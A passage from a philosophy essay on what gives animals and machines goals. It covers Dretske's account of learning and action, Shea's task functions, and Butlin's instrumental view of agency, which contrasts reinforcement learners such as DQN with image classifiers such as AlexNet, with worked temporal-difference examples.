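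The three conditions give the bird a belief, but its goal comes from Dretske's account of desire. A pure desire for a stimulus, such as the taste of the pellets, is the tendency for an inner state to become connected to a movement when the movement brings that stimulus. The bird wants the taste in the sense that it is set up to learn whatever movements produce it.

### Why learning?

A thermostat has an inner state that correlates with cold and causes heating, but it has not learned anything, so on Dretske's theory it does not act. He excludes plants for the same reason. His example is the scarlet gilia, a wildflower that hummingbirds pollinate until they leave during the flowering season. Paige and Whitham's *Individual and population shifts in flower color by scarlet gilia* reports that the flowers become paler as the birds depart, and that paler flowers attract the remaining pollinator,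 a hawkmoth. Botanists say that the plant changes colour to attract pollinators. Dretske objects that it would change colour whether or not this attracted any.

That is true of a single plant in a single summer. But Paige and Whitham compared plants that did and did not change colour, and found that the change improved reproductive success. If pale flowers had never attracted moths, gilias might well not change colour today. We can therefore ask, as Dennett (1991) does in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, why learning has to connect the environment, the inner state and the behaviour, when evolution or design could do it. Among the gilia's ancestors, for example, some inner state correlated with the season, and this correlation helps to explain why the state now causes the flowers to fade.

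A defender of Dretske could reply that selection explains only why such plants are common, whereas learning changes the individual and so explains why a particular bird's visual state makes it peck. The reply has some force. But suppose that one bird learns to peck at red pellets and another hatches with exactly the same connection in its brain. The reply implies that only the first bird is acting when it pecks, even though the two behave alike from then on. Butlin finds it unsatisfying to defend this result only by saying that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents. He mentions a better justification, that an agent needs some independence from the information that went into its original form, but thinks it needs more argument.

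The philosopher Jonathan Bennett excludes thermostats without mentioning learning. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he points out that a single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does that might tempt us to talk of goals. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he argues that an animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and that no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food therefore identifies a pattern that a chemical explanation would not. This test would presumably also exclude the gilia's colour change, and it treats the two birds alike.

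Ludwig's main objection threatens the reason for requiring learning in the first place. The bird's visual state gets the function of indicating red pellets only when learning connects it to pecking. So its having that function cannot explain how the connection arose. The explanation is that the state had earlier gone along with red pellets, before it represented anything. If that is right, content does not explain behaviour even in the bird. A teleosemanticist could accept this and say that content only sets a standard for the behaviour. But then Dretske has lost his main reason for preferring learning to evolution, since evolution can supply a standard too. (Butlin has a different complaint, which is that ordinary image classifiers also meet the three conditions.)

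### Ends that no part represents

A maggot crawling away from a light is a good test of the view that goals are what parts represent. The psychologist Staddon describes how it swings its head from side to side, compares the brightness at successive moments to find the direction of the light, and then crawls the other way. It looks as if it is searching, and it does this without long-term memory.

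Experimenters can trick the maggot by turning an overhead light on whenever it turns one way and off whenever it turns the other. The maggot then heads in the direction that went with less light, although that direction leads nowhere darker. Its senses and muscles are working properly, but it is natural to say that the maggot has failed to get away from the light. Its inner states seem to represent at most something like "brighter now, so turn", and none of them has to represent a dark place as somewhere to reach.

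A defender of the view can give the sceptic's reply about the thrush, that the maggot has no goal and only its steering mechanism has failed. This reply is quite convincing for some behaviour. For example, when an egg rolls out of the nest, a greylag goose hooks it with her bill and pulls it back. *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* describes this as a fixed pattern that is set off by a particular stimulus and takes the same form every time. The pattern's function is to return eggs to the nest, and we can explain it without supposing that the goose has the returned egg in mind.

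The reply works less well for animals that learn. Dretske's bird learned to peck because of a taste, and if the taste changed, it could learn to do something else. On his account, the desire for the taste is only a tendency for connections to form, which is a fact about how the bird changes. Nothing in the bird has to represent the taste as something to achieve. If this tendency is enough to give the bird a goal, an animal can pursue a goal that no part of it represents.

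A part of the bird does not represent the taste just because it has the function of getting it. If having the function of producing an effect were enough for representing it, the heart would represent the pumping of blood. Teleosemantics therefore needs a stricter test for what counts as a representation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the debate has concentrated more on what representations mean than on this question. A stricter test will mean that more of the simple animals have no goals. That may be right for maggots, but it is harder to believe of a bird that keeps adjusting its behaviour until it gets what it likes.

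### Many parts, one pursuer

The view is clear to apply when a single desire controls behavior. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, not knowing that the stream has dried up, and happens to find a pool on the way. The monkey's belief has not performed its function, but its desire has, and we can say that the monkey got what it wanted.

If there is also a leopard beside the pool, the monkey's thirst and fear compete, much as food and safety did for the antelope, and neither state determines how well the monkey has done overall. On Papineau's theory, both states ultimately serve survival and reproduction, and that shared end would settle the conflict. But he denies that either state aims at it, so the monkey's desires don't represent it.

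Dennett has long defended the view that a mind divides into simpler and simpler sub-agents, each with a smaller job. This shows how parts with modest abilities can together carry out a large task. But the division starts from the task of the whole, so it doesn't explain what gave the whole that task. Dennett also takes seriously Douglas Hofstadter's suggestion that nature often works differently, with much activity that has no purpose at first and only later takes on a small role in a larger process. If so, the larger process may help explain the functions of its parts, as well as being explained by them.

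Cooperation between parts is not enough to make them one pursuer either. When a beaver notices danger, it slaps the water with its tail and nearby beavers dive. The producer and consumers of this signal are whole animals, and Millikan's theory applies to them just as it does to the frog's eye and tongue. If the splash is also an order to dive, then a directive representation passes between animals that evolved to work together. But nobody would conclude that the beavers form one large animal with the goal of staying safe.

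The view that a goal belongs to whatever system the representation controls needs an independent account of what counts as one system. On this view, getting water is the monkey's goal because thirst moves the monkey's legs. But the splash sends several beavers under the water at once, so we need a separate reason to count a monkey as one system and a group of beavers as several. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, instead starts with the outcomes a whole system produces and uses them to work out what its parts represent.

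## Shea's task functions and the outcomes of whole organisms

Shea asks what a squirrel is getting done before asking what its brain represents. The squirrel crawls along a thin branch to a bird feeder, loses its balance in the wind, recovers, gets past the squirrel-proof collar and reaches the nuts. Getting the nuts is something the whole animal does, and Shea calls this kind of outcome a task function.

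Shea uses task functions in a theory of representation in unconscious processes, such as those that guide a reaching hand. He sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states, and he does not offer task functions as an analysis of biological function. But they are natural candidates for whole-system goals, because they are outcomes that a system achieves in its surroundings and can fail to achieve.

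Nagel looked at present behaviour, and the selected-effects theory looks at history. A task function requires something from each.

### Robust outcomes

An output F of a system S is a robust outcome function of S if it meets two conditions:

- S produces F in response to a range of different inputs.
- S manages to produce F across a range of external conditions that bear on its success.

"Output" here covers eye movements, lever pulls, and more distant consequences, such as winning £50 by potting a ball at pool.

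Experiments on reaching show what robustness involves. If an experimenter secretly shifts a target while a person's eyes are jumping towards it, the person's hand changes course and still reaches it. People who put on prism goggles that displace the view by 15 degrees miss by nearly that much at first, but hit the target again after repeated attempts. When they take the goggles off, they miss in the opposite direction until they readjust. Correcting a reach in progress and adapting to the goggles are separate abilities, since patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, can still correct their reach but do not adapt.

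Shea's conditions are weaker than some philosophers would like, because they do not require a system to have several means to its end. A plant may get a seed into a sunny gap in the forest by scattering seeds in every direction. This outcome is robust if several different cues about the season trigger the scattering and it works wherever the gap is. But the inputs must differ in kind. A mechanism that responds at 20°C and also at 19.5°C has responded to one sort of input, whereas one that responds to warmth and also to brighter light has responded to two. A ball that shook itself constantly would reach the bottom of a rough crater from many starting points, but this is not a robust outcome function of the ball, because it would shake in the same way whatever was happening around it.

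### How outcomes become stabilised

Shea adds a condition about the past, because robustness alone would let a broken thermostat count as succeeding at whatever it now does reliably. An output is a stabilised function of a system if producing it has systematically helped to explain why the system, or others of its lineage, still produces it. Wright's analysis had this form, but it wrongly gave the leaking hose a function. Shea thinks any single formula is likely to count too many things as functions, so he accepts only three specific processes.

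One is natural selection, where the output has contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it. This covers behaviour that people pass on culturally and behaviour that selection has favoured but not spread through a whole population.

An output can also help to keep an individual organism alive. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. Often enough, this takes it somewhere safer. The bacterium is still there, and still disposed to tumble, partly because tumbling has kept it alive. This process is less selective than the other two, since survival preserves everything the bacterium is disposed to do. It also comes close to giving the hose a task function. Shea excludes the hose by restricting this clause to organisms, a category he takes from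 biology without defining it. That is fair, but it leaves open why an organism's persistence should count and a hose's should not.

The remaining process is learning from feedback. A person in an experiment might learn to press a different key for each of two pictures, because correct answers earn points that the experimenter will exchange for money. The points explain the habit, since evolution has not linked those keys to those pictures and pressing them does nothing to keep the person alive. Learning can even give an animal a task function that harms it, as when a rat learns to press a lever that sends an electric current into the reward centres of its brain.

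The words "directly" and "systematically" limit which past outcomes can give an action a function. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to preserve the habit, but only getting the grape does so directly. An action that once brought a benefit by a fluke acquires no function from it, because the benefit was not systematic.

On Shea's full definition, an output F is a task function of S if F is a robust outcome function of S and either F is a stabilised function of S or somebody intentionally designed S to produce F. The definition mentions design separately because people can build things for outcomes that no feedback would sustain. An engineer could make a robot that finds its way to a power source from anywhere in a building and uses the energy to blow itself up. Such functions depend on what the engineer had in mind, so Shea leaves them out when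 he explains where content comes from in the first place.

### A machine that finds its charger

Shea illustrates the account with an imaginary machine that moves back and forth along a line. It has four internal states. A register *r* varies with the machine's position, and a second register *t* holds a fixed value. The machine subtracts *r* from *t* to get δ, and δ sets the fourth state, *a*, which drives the wheels.

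If *t* is 10 and the machine is at position 4, δ is 6 and the wheels carry the machine forward. As it moves, *r* rises and δ shrinks until, at position 10, δ is zero and the machine stops. If somebody pushes it to 12, δ becomes −2 and the machine moves back to 10. Reaching position 10 is therefore a robust outcome function.

So far, however, the machine cannot fail at anything. If a fault changed *t* to 7, the machine would go to 7 just as reliably, and we would have no grounds for calling this a mistake rather than a new success. (The same is true of a machine that an earthquake happened to throw together.)

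Now suppose that there is a power source at position 10 and that the machine stops for good if it never recharges. It is still running, and still heading for 10, partly because it has reached 10 before. Shea says that reaching 10 is now a task function. Strictly, his definition does not allow this, because the persistence clause applies only to organisms and the machine is not one. But he also describes a version that learns, in which *t* changes at random from time to time until the machine happens to reach the power source, and recharging then fixes *t* at its current value. Here feedback has stabilised the outcome, which satisfies the definition, so the machine now fails if a fault sends it to 7.

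Only at this point do the internal states acquire contents. Each of them correlates with many things. If a lamp stands at one end of the line, *r* correlates with the brightness of the light as well as with the machine's position. We could use brightness to explain how the machine reaches its charger, but we would have to add that brightness goes with position. The correlation with position explains the machine's success without any such addition. Shea calls correlations of this kind "unmediated explanatory information", and he holds that they fix what a state represents:

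| Internal state | What it does | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | varies with the machine's location | where the machine is |
| *t* | holds the value that recharging fixed | where the power source is |
| δ | equals *t* minus *r* | how far the machine is from the power source |
| *a* | drives the wheels | the velocity of the machine |

He also offers a practical, though fallible, test. If noise in the machine sometimes causes errors in *r*, making *r* a better guide to position would get the machine to its charger more often, and would help more than making it a better guide to brightness. The machine is so simple that it remains indeterminate whether *t* represents a power source or merely a place worth reaching.

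On Shea's later account of directive content, *t* also works as an order, because the machine keeps moving until *r* matches it. On this account, *t* represents the charger as the place to go because reaching the charger is already the machine's task. Papineau's theory suggests the reverse, that the machine has this task because *t* represents the charger as the place to go.

So a system can have a task function that none of its parts represents. In a reply to critics, Shea discusses a frog whose brain has been destroyed. The frog can still wipe an irritant off various parts of its body, using different limbs. Removing the irritant seems to be a robust outcome, but that leaves open whether anything inside the frog represents where the irritant is. Likewise, getting away from light could be a task function of the maggot that crawls away from it, whether or not the maggot represents a dark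 place.

### Why robustness and stabilisation go together

Shea argues that the alternatives in his definition are more than a list of convenient cases, because robustness and stabilisation tend to occur together in nature, for reasons that biology can explain. When selection favours an outcome, it can also favour whatever makes the outcome more reliable. For example, animals have evolved several backup mechanisms to ensure that the traits a male needs all develop together. Learning adds new routes to an outcome and better ways of telling when to take them. Survival contributes less directly. Shea grants that it does not make any particular behaviour more robust, but an animal must be alive to produce any outcome, and surviving gives it time to learn.

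Shea's main example is the mountain chickadee, a small bird that hides food and can find it again from many starting points and in many conditions. Finding hidden food kept the bird's ancestors alive, has kept this bird alive, and has reinforced the way it searches.

Very often there is also a third feature, an internal mechanism whose states correlate with relevant things in the surroundings, as *r* and δ do in the machine. Shea thinks this cluster of features explains why talk of representation is so useful in science. The history explains why the animal produces the outcome and the mechanism explains how, so we can explain success by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation.

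The cluster also reveals patterns we would otherwise miss. The thumbs of a teenager playing a game on a phone seem to move at random until we can see the screen. Similarly, the movements of a rat's limbs make sense only when we know where the rat and the food are. But we gain nothing by saying that the firing pin of a rifle represents the pull of a finger, because one fixed chain of causes leads from the finger to the bullet.

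This at least partly answers the demand for a principle behind the list. The three processes belong together because they are the ones that accompany robust outcomes in living things. Shea supports this claim with examples and plausible mechanisms rather than a count of cases, and persistence is the weakest of the three. He also acknowledges that some cases are marginal. The rat with the lever has a real task function, but he thinks task functions would explain very little if they were all like that one.

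### Rupert on success and failure

In a 2021 commentary on Shea, the philosopher Robert Rupert objects that this makes success and failure central to a science that has little use for them. On his view, cognitive scientists try to explain why people's behaviour departs from the null hypothesis, which is roughly what we would expect if the things measured were unconnected. For example, when people read a page and then answer questions about it, their answers correlate with the text, and psychologists want to know what produces the correlation. A parent may call the result a success, just as a farmer may call a hurricane bad, but scientists can explain both without these judgments.

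Rupert lists behaviour that psychologists explain using representations, even though it is hard to say what would count as success. For example, people ruffle the hair of someone they love, or throw a broken can-opener across the room. Someone who has seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it may become more likely to write "lamp" when listing furniture. Rupert also doubts that the doodles on the cover of his notebook can be traced to biological needs such as food and shelter.

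Shea replies that he uses "success" as a neutral term, which covers both catching a child who falls off a climbing frame and stabbing somebody in the heart. He accepts Rupert's examples of what cognitive science explains, but treats which outcomes count as successes as a separate question. He argues that delusions fit his scheme because patients' lives go wrong partly through misrepresenting the world. Priming is different because it depends on the physical states that carry content, not on the content itself.

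The reply fully answers the objection that task functions involve hidden value judgments, since Shea treats them as a purely descriptive category. It is less successful against the objection about doodling. If the states that guide a doodling hand have contents, either doodling serves a task function that nobody has identified, or the states must get their contents from other things they do. This is a serious problem for a general theory of representation, but a much smaller one for an account of goals, which need not assign a goal to every doodle.

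### Egan on content as a gloss

In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan (2020) disputes the step from task functions to contents. The frog's visual signal correlates with flies, with small dark moving things and with nutritious flying objects. All three correlations are objective, and Egan thinks the frog exploits all of them. Shea prefers the one that explains the frog's feeding without further information, but Egan argues that this only shows that theorists like simple explanations, and that nothing in nature singles out that correlation.

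Shea answers that causes single out the right description. Suppose that a rat sets off from a place in a maze that happens to have a black dot on the floor, and reaches food. Its route led to the food because of where it started, and the dot had no effect. Similarly, a frog's prey helps it survive because the prey is nutritious, not because it is black. An object's mass is likewise what tips a set of scales, even if its volume varies with its mass. This seems right, and it rules out "small dark thing", but Shea accepts that it may not decide between "fly" and "nutritious flying object".

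Egan also argues that, even if the cluster is real, calling an internal state a representation adds only a convenient gloss, because we can cite the state, its correlations and the outcome without mentioning content. Shea replies that the history of stabilisation, not correlations alone, determines which robust outcomes are successes. But Egan could include that history in her explanation and still leave content out. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she still holds that attributions of content always serve some practical purpose. Heemskerk defends the explanatory role of content against her in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*.

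This dispute matters less for whole-system goals than one might expect. Egan praises Shea's description of the cluster and accepts that it doesn't appeal to representation until he tries to secure determinate content. Even if she is right, the frog still has the task of getting food and still fails when it swallows a pellet. Her objection would be a much more serious problem for a theory that identified the frog's goal with the content of an inner state.

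### One animal, many tasks

Shea accepts that the living world is full of goal-directedness in Aristotle's sense, by which he means robust outcomes with a stabilising history. There is a good case for agreeing, since getting worms is an output of the thrush and not of its eyes or legs. When the thrush searches a lawn and gets no worms, its own behaviour therefore fails by a standard that comes from its history.

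But a task function sets a standard only for the behaviour that serves it, and one animal has many task functions. In some species of spider, the male approaches and mates with a female that will then eat him. Approaching her is a task function because males that did so left offspring. The male also has mechanisms that maintain his body, and their results can be task functions because they have kept him alive. When he mates and is eaten, he performs one task function but can no longer perform the others. Shea acknowledges that task functions can conflict like this. His definition lists selection, learning and persistence as alternatives and gives none of them priority.

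Shea also does not treat fitness as a single task that all the others serve. He denies that selection favoured the frog's tongue strike for catching "something that will promote fitness", because this only restates the success it is supposed to explain. Survival may well be a task function of many animals, but it would be one among others, and the spider gives up its own survival.

Shea notes that many organisms settle such conflicts with a system for deciding which of their directive representations to act on, for instance by giving desires different strengths. He counts this as an extra sophistication that a system can lack and still have task functions. The strength of a desire explains what an animal does, not whether it did well. So the hungry antelope that stays in cover all day is as hard to assess by its task functions as by its present behaviour alone.

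In many animals, balancing feeding against hiding is probably itself a robust outcome that selection or learning has stabilised, as a defender of task functions could reply. But balancing is only one more task unless it governs the others, and we would still need to know what makes one balance better than another. Shea's later work discusses the unity of a system's purposes, but the definition of a task function does not require any unity. If the antelope is making a mistake, it is because of what it will lose later by hiding now, and a standard for the whole animal would have to take that loss into account.

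## Butlin's account of goals that govern a whole system

A hungry antelope that leaves cover gains nothing at first. It takes a risk for the sake of grass that it will reach some minutes later. Larry Wright, who defined functions by their consequence etiology, also defined what it is to do one thing for the sake of another. Trusted (1987), in *Teleological Explanations*, sets out his formula. A system S does B for the sake of G if and only if:

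- B tends to bring about G.
- B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Koons (1998) finds the same analysis in Charles Taylor's *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). The antelope fits this analysis if leaving cover usually leads to food and the antelope leaves cover because of this.

A heart also fits the formula, since its beating tends to circulate the blood and hearts beat because beating has that effect. If the formula were enough, the heart would be pursuing circulation in the same sense that the antelope is pursuing grass. Trusted distinguishes the two cases by saying that explanations by purpose ascribe active behaviour, while explanations by function suggest something more passive. That doesn't help much, since the heart is one of the most active things in the body.

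*Wright on teleological descriptions of goal-directed behavior* (1983) raises other objections. One is that intentional human action has no consequence etiology. A person who tries a new remedy acts on a belief about it, and would do the same if the remedy tended to do nothing. Another is that the formula cannot cover some behaviour directed at impossible goals, because nothing tends to bring about an impossible outcome. The paper also argues that Wright has not removed the threat of backward causation from animal behaviour. Learning can answer this last objection as selection does for the zebra's stripes, because earlier trips out of cover shaped the antelope's habit.

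In his 2022 paper, Butlin tries to explain the difference between the heart and the antelope by the kind of history each has. He says the processes that generate norms share five elements: an entity with changeable features, an environment, inputs, outputs, and feedback that determines which features persist. When such a process stabilises a feature, the feature's function is to bring about the effect that led the process to preserve it.

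All five elements can be present without the entity having a goal. Butlin thinks that having a goal also depends on how feedback changes the entity, and he illustrates this with two kinds of machine learning.

### An image classifier that pursues nothing

In supervised learning, a system learns from a training set of pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, where each y is the correct output for its x. An unknown function *f* maps each x to its y, and the system's task is to find a function *h* that approximates *f*.

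AlexNet, a landmark neural network from 2012, learned in this way to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. It receives a picture and assigns a probability to each category. An algorithm then compares this output with the correct label, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many pictures, the network usually gives the highest probability to the right category.

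AlexNet meets all three of Dretske's conditions for action. Some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas. The network learns to answer "panda" when that pattern occurs. It learns this partly because of the correlation, since training tends to preserve weights that lead from the pattern to the correct label. If Dretske is right, AlexNet acts when it labels a panda, much as his bird acts when it pecks at a red pellet.

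Butlin concludes that Dretske's conditions are too weak. AlexNet has the function of classifying pictures, but it pursues no goal. Having a function does not make something an agent, since a heart has a function and is not an agent. A follower of Dretske might accept that AlexNet is a very modest kind of agent. To answer this, Butlin needs to find something that explains the behaviour of agents but cannot explain AlexNet's outputs, because it is not enough that few people would naturally call AlexNet an agent.

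### Learning from reward

Butlin's account draws on reinforcement learning. A reinforcement-learning system receives information about the state of its environment and produces an output, which researchers call an "action". It then receives information about the new state and a reward, which is a number that can be positive, negative or zero. The new state depends on the old state and the action, usually with some element of chance. A "policy" is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

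Reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning in two ways. Supervised learning uses labels that give the correct answer, but a reinforcement learner may receive a reward of 3 with no indication of whether another output would have earned 5. A reinforcement learner's outputs also change the situations it will face, while AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

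Butlin's example is DQN, short for "Deep Q-Network", which reached human-level performance on Atari video games in 2015. It saw the pixels that a human player would see and made the moves that a human player could make. The reward was the change in the score. (DQN trained on each game separately, and lost its ability to play one when it trained on another.) The five elements apply to both machines, but the feedback differs:

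| Element | AlexNet | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Entity and its features | a network and its weights | a network and its weights |
| Environment | a collection of labelled pictures | a video game |
| Input | one picture | the pixels on the screen |
| Output | a probability for each category | a move in the game |
| Feedback | the correct label | the change in score and the next screen |

In many games, a move that leaves the score unchanged is the only way to reach a place where points can be won. Such a move has instrumental value, which is an output's worth as a means to later success, apart from any immediate payoff. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, gives the example of making coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding them still has a high expected value because it is a step toward the coffee.

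DQN has to learn which of its moves are like grinding beans. It estimates a function Q(s, a), the expected total reward after doing *a* in state *s*, and chooses the move with the highest estimate. It isn't given the true values, so it corrects each estimate using the next one. Haas explains the method with an example from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Suppose that on Monday you predict a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday you revise this to 60 per cent. You could wait until Saturday to check Monday's prediction, but you can also lower it straight away, because Tuesday's is probably better informed.

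The size of the correction depends on the "temporal-difference error":

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and Q(s′, a′) is the current estimate for the best action in that state. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The first two terms add up to a revised estimate of the action's value, and subtracting the old estimate gives the error. The system then changes the old estimate by a fraction of the error, and this fraction is called the step size.

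### Two routes from the same state

A small example shows what the formula does. In state s1, a system can choose action a3, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or a2, which gives no reward and leads to state s2. The only action in s2 is a4, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The step size is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and every estimate starts at 0.

The system first tries a3. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so Q(s1, a3) rises to 0.5. Next time it tries a2. No reward arrives and the estimate for a4 is still 0, so the error is 0 and Q(s1, a2) stays at 0. The system then takes a4 and receives a reward of 10, which raises Q(s2, a4) to 5.

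At this point the estimate for a3 is 0.5 and the estimate for a2 is 0. A system that always took the option with the highest estimate would choose a3 forever, so a reinforcement learner must sometimes try an option that looks worse. When this one tries a2 again, it reaches a state that it now values at 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and Q(s1, a2) rises to 2.25. From then on it prefers a2, although a2 has never directly produced a reward.

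| Time through a2 and a4 | Error for a2 | Q(s1, a2) afterwards | Error for a4 | Q(s2, a4) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Second | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Third | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| After very many | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

Credit for the 10 has moved back one step, from the action that earned it to the earlier action that made it available. In a longer chain, it would keep moving back one step at a time.

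If γ is 0, the error for a2 is 0 + 0 − 0 on every run, so Q(s1, a2) stays at 0 while Q(s1, a3) rises towards 1. The system settles on a3 and gets a reward of 1 each time. It still learns that a4 is worth 10, but this never affects what it does in s1.

Both versions learn from feedback, which preserves dispositions because of their effects. But only the first version ever does something because of what that will allow it to do next. It chooses a2 because a2 has led to a state from which it could earn 10. We can't explain AlexNet's outputs this way. If it labels a picture "panda", we can say that weights like these gave correct answers in training, but not that the label helped AlexNet reach some later picture.

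### The instrumental view

Butlin calls his theory of agency the "instrumental view". An entity is an agent, on this view, if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Some of its outputs are selective responses to its inputs, and it produces them as the result of a process that includes learning.
- That process is sensitive to instrumental value.

A process is sensitive to instrumental value if information about which inputs follow which outputs influences it and it has the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction. Butlin also intends this as an account of goals. All agents, and only agents, have goals in his sense.

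He tests the view on several other kinds of system. R-Max, an algorithm that builds a model of its environment, keeps one table of the state to expect after each action and another of the reward to expect in each state. It uses these tables to calculate the outcome of every possible sequence of actions, up to a fixed number of steps ahead, and takes the first action of the best sequence. In the example above, a system that looked two steps ahead would choose a2, because 10 is more than 1, and a system that looked one step ahead would choose a3. R-Max looks several steps ahead and has learned the contents of its tables, so systems that use it are agents.

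Monte Carlo control uses no such model. A system follows one policy over many episodes, all of which end, and records the total reward that followed each choice. It averages these totals, shifts its policy towards the choices with higher averages, and repeats. Such a system could learn that choosing a2 in s1 is followed by a total reward of 10 without representing that a2 leads to s2. Butlin still counts it as an agent, since a2's average is high only because a2 leads to s2.

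For Butlin, a bandit solver is not generally an agent. It faces something like a row of slot machines, each of which pays out at random from its own range, and it has to learn which machine pays best. Like DQN, it receives rewards but no correct answers. But pulling one lever does not change which levers are there next time, so it has no effects on later inputs to use. Butlin's distinction therefore depends on whether a system learns to use the effects of one output on the next input, not on whether it learns from reward.

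A planner is not an agent either, but for another reason. The programmer gives it a complete model of its environment, and it calculates the best policy. Its outputs are instrumental, as are those of a robot that someone has programmed to run through one particular maze, but neither machine learned what leads to what. Butlin says that planners have little autonomy. He does not simply add a requirement of learning to a requirement of instrumental behaviour, because the learning itself has to be sensitive to instrumental value. (He therefore denies agency to a system that supervised learning has trained to copy a reinforcement learner's moves, but grants it to a reinforcement learner that has stopped learning.)

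One objection to Butlin's verdict on bandits is that an engineer could package a2 and a4 as a single output. The system would then choose in s1 between two options, with rewards of 10 and 1, and a bandit solver would soon learn to choose the better one. It would make the same movements and get the same reward as a system that chooses a2 and a4 separately, yet Butlin would have to deny that it is an agent. He could reply that the packaged system never takes in s2 as an input and so could not respond if s2 turned out differently. This difference is real, but it doesn't affect what happens in an environment this predictable. So on his account, whether a machine has a goal can depend on how its outputs are divided, and he gives no rule for dividing them.

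*Instrumentality makes agents agenty*, a LessWrong post, draws a similar contrast but treats it as a matter of degree. Its scale runs from a predictor whose every output is graded immediately to a system that learns a game with thousands of steps before any reward, so that almost everything it learns is an intermediate step. Butlin's definition has no such scale, although he thinks a reinforcement learner becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does.

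According to the university course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin's later version of the view counts an entity as an agent if it can produce outputs that may be explained by its sensitivity to instrumental value. Sensitivity now means that the system modifies itself in response to information about goals, and so becomes more likely to produce outputs that serve those goals over several steps. This excludes a single lucky change. But a definition that refers to goals cannot explain what it is to have one, so the 2022 version, which refers only to a kind of feedback, is the better guide to where goals come from.

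### Why the goal belongs to the whole

Butlin ascribes the goal to the whole system because only the whole system goes through an episode. Explaining outputs by what they contribute to reward over an episode means ascribing a goal to whatever goes through that episode. A single weight in DQN, for example, does not receive the screen image or choose a move.

AlexNet as a whole also receives pictures and produces labels, but according to Butlin, accurate labelling is not a goal of the whole network. Doing well overall just consists in getting each picture right, and each label can be judged separately. Whether a move in a game is good depends on what the system can do afterwards, so it can't be judged on its own.

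This helps answer the sceptic who says that a thrush's foraging routine is just another trait with a function. The sceptic could say that the example machine's disposition to choose a2 has the function of leading to s2, that its disposition to choose a4 has the function of earning 10, and that nothing else needs explaining. But suppose s2 also offered a second, worthless action, and a fault made the machine choose it every time. The disposition to choose a2 would still lead to s2, just as a healthy heart goes on pumping when the lungs fail. Yet a2 would now be the wrong choice, because it would earn nothing and a3 would earn 1. The sceptic's list of functions does not capture this mistake, which we can describe only by considering everything the machine will do in the episode.

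Butlin's definition requires the learning process to have a function, which comes from natural selection or from a designer, so the goals he describes depend on at least one function. A sceptic might therefore say that the machine's goal is really the learning rule's function. But the rule is supposed to improve the machine's choices, while the choices are supposed to bring reward, so the rule can work perfectly while the machine does badly, for example early in training or during a run of bad luck.

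It is harder to say where the whole system ends. Haas notes that researchers often treat parts of an agent's own body as belonging to its environment, because they use "agent" only for whatever learns and decides. On this description, a thrush's wings and stomach fall outside the learner, and only some part of its brain goes through episodes. Butlin's argument shows that the goal belongs to the whole learner, but we need a further argument to show that the learner is the whole bird.

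### Habits and reasons

Butlin claims only to have found one of the ways in which activity can have a goal. A machine can have a goal in this sense without having anything in mind. Butlin says he is not describing what it is for a person to act with a goal in mind, and he does not use "goal-directed" as psychologists do, for behaviour that contrasts with habit.

Psychologists distinguish habitual from goal-directed control. In habitual control, an animal has learned how good each action is in a given situation, without representing what the action leads to. In goal-directed control, it represents the value of outcomes and which actions produce them, and uses both to work out what to do. Habitual control corresponds roughly to reinforcement learning without a model, as in DQN, and goal-directed control to reinforcement learning with one, as in R-Max. DQN is therefore habitual by the psychologists'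 standard, although on Butlin's view it has a goal.

In the example of the two routes, suppose the machine's estimates have settled at 9 for a2, 10 for a4 and 1 for a3, and then a4 stops producing a reward. After the next run, the estimate for a4 falls to 5, but the estimate for a2 is still 9. It takes six unrewarded runs in all before the estimate for a2 drops below 1 and the machine switches to a3. A system with a model would only need to change the entry for a4 to zero, and it would choose a3 the next time.

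Butlin makes more of this difference in a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023). He assumes that there are several forms of agency and argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for the minimal form. Those that use a model to search forward through possible futures have a further form, which he thinks we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Such a system represents and acts on facts that count in favour of an action, given its goals. For example, the fact that a2 leads to s2, where 10 is available, is a reason to choose a2, and a system with a model represents this fact and uses it. Facts of this kind also influence DQN's choices, but DQN stores only the resulting estimates.

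Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, accepts much of this. He treats agency as having five dimensions, one of which is planning, and takes Butlin's learned sensitivity to instrumental value as the minimum for planning. But he thinks that what Butlin calls acting for reasons is only goal-directed control. Brains constantly calculate the outcomes of possible movements in ways their owners can't notice or reconsider, and it would be odd to say that a person acts for a reason each time. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs it can freely combine and revise, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether a reason can belong to the system in less demanding ways.

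Dung's objection seems right about reasons, and Butlin grants that philosophers often mean something more demanding by "intentional action". The objection does not affect the 2022 account of goals, because DQN does not act for reasons on either view, but it does count against treating a goal of Butlin's kind as a simple version of a human purpose.

### Competing goals and the source of reward

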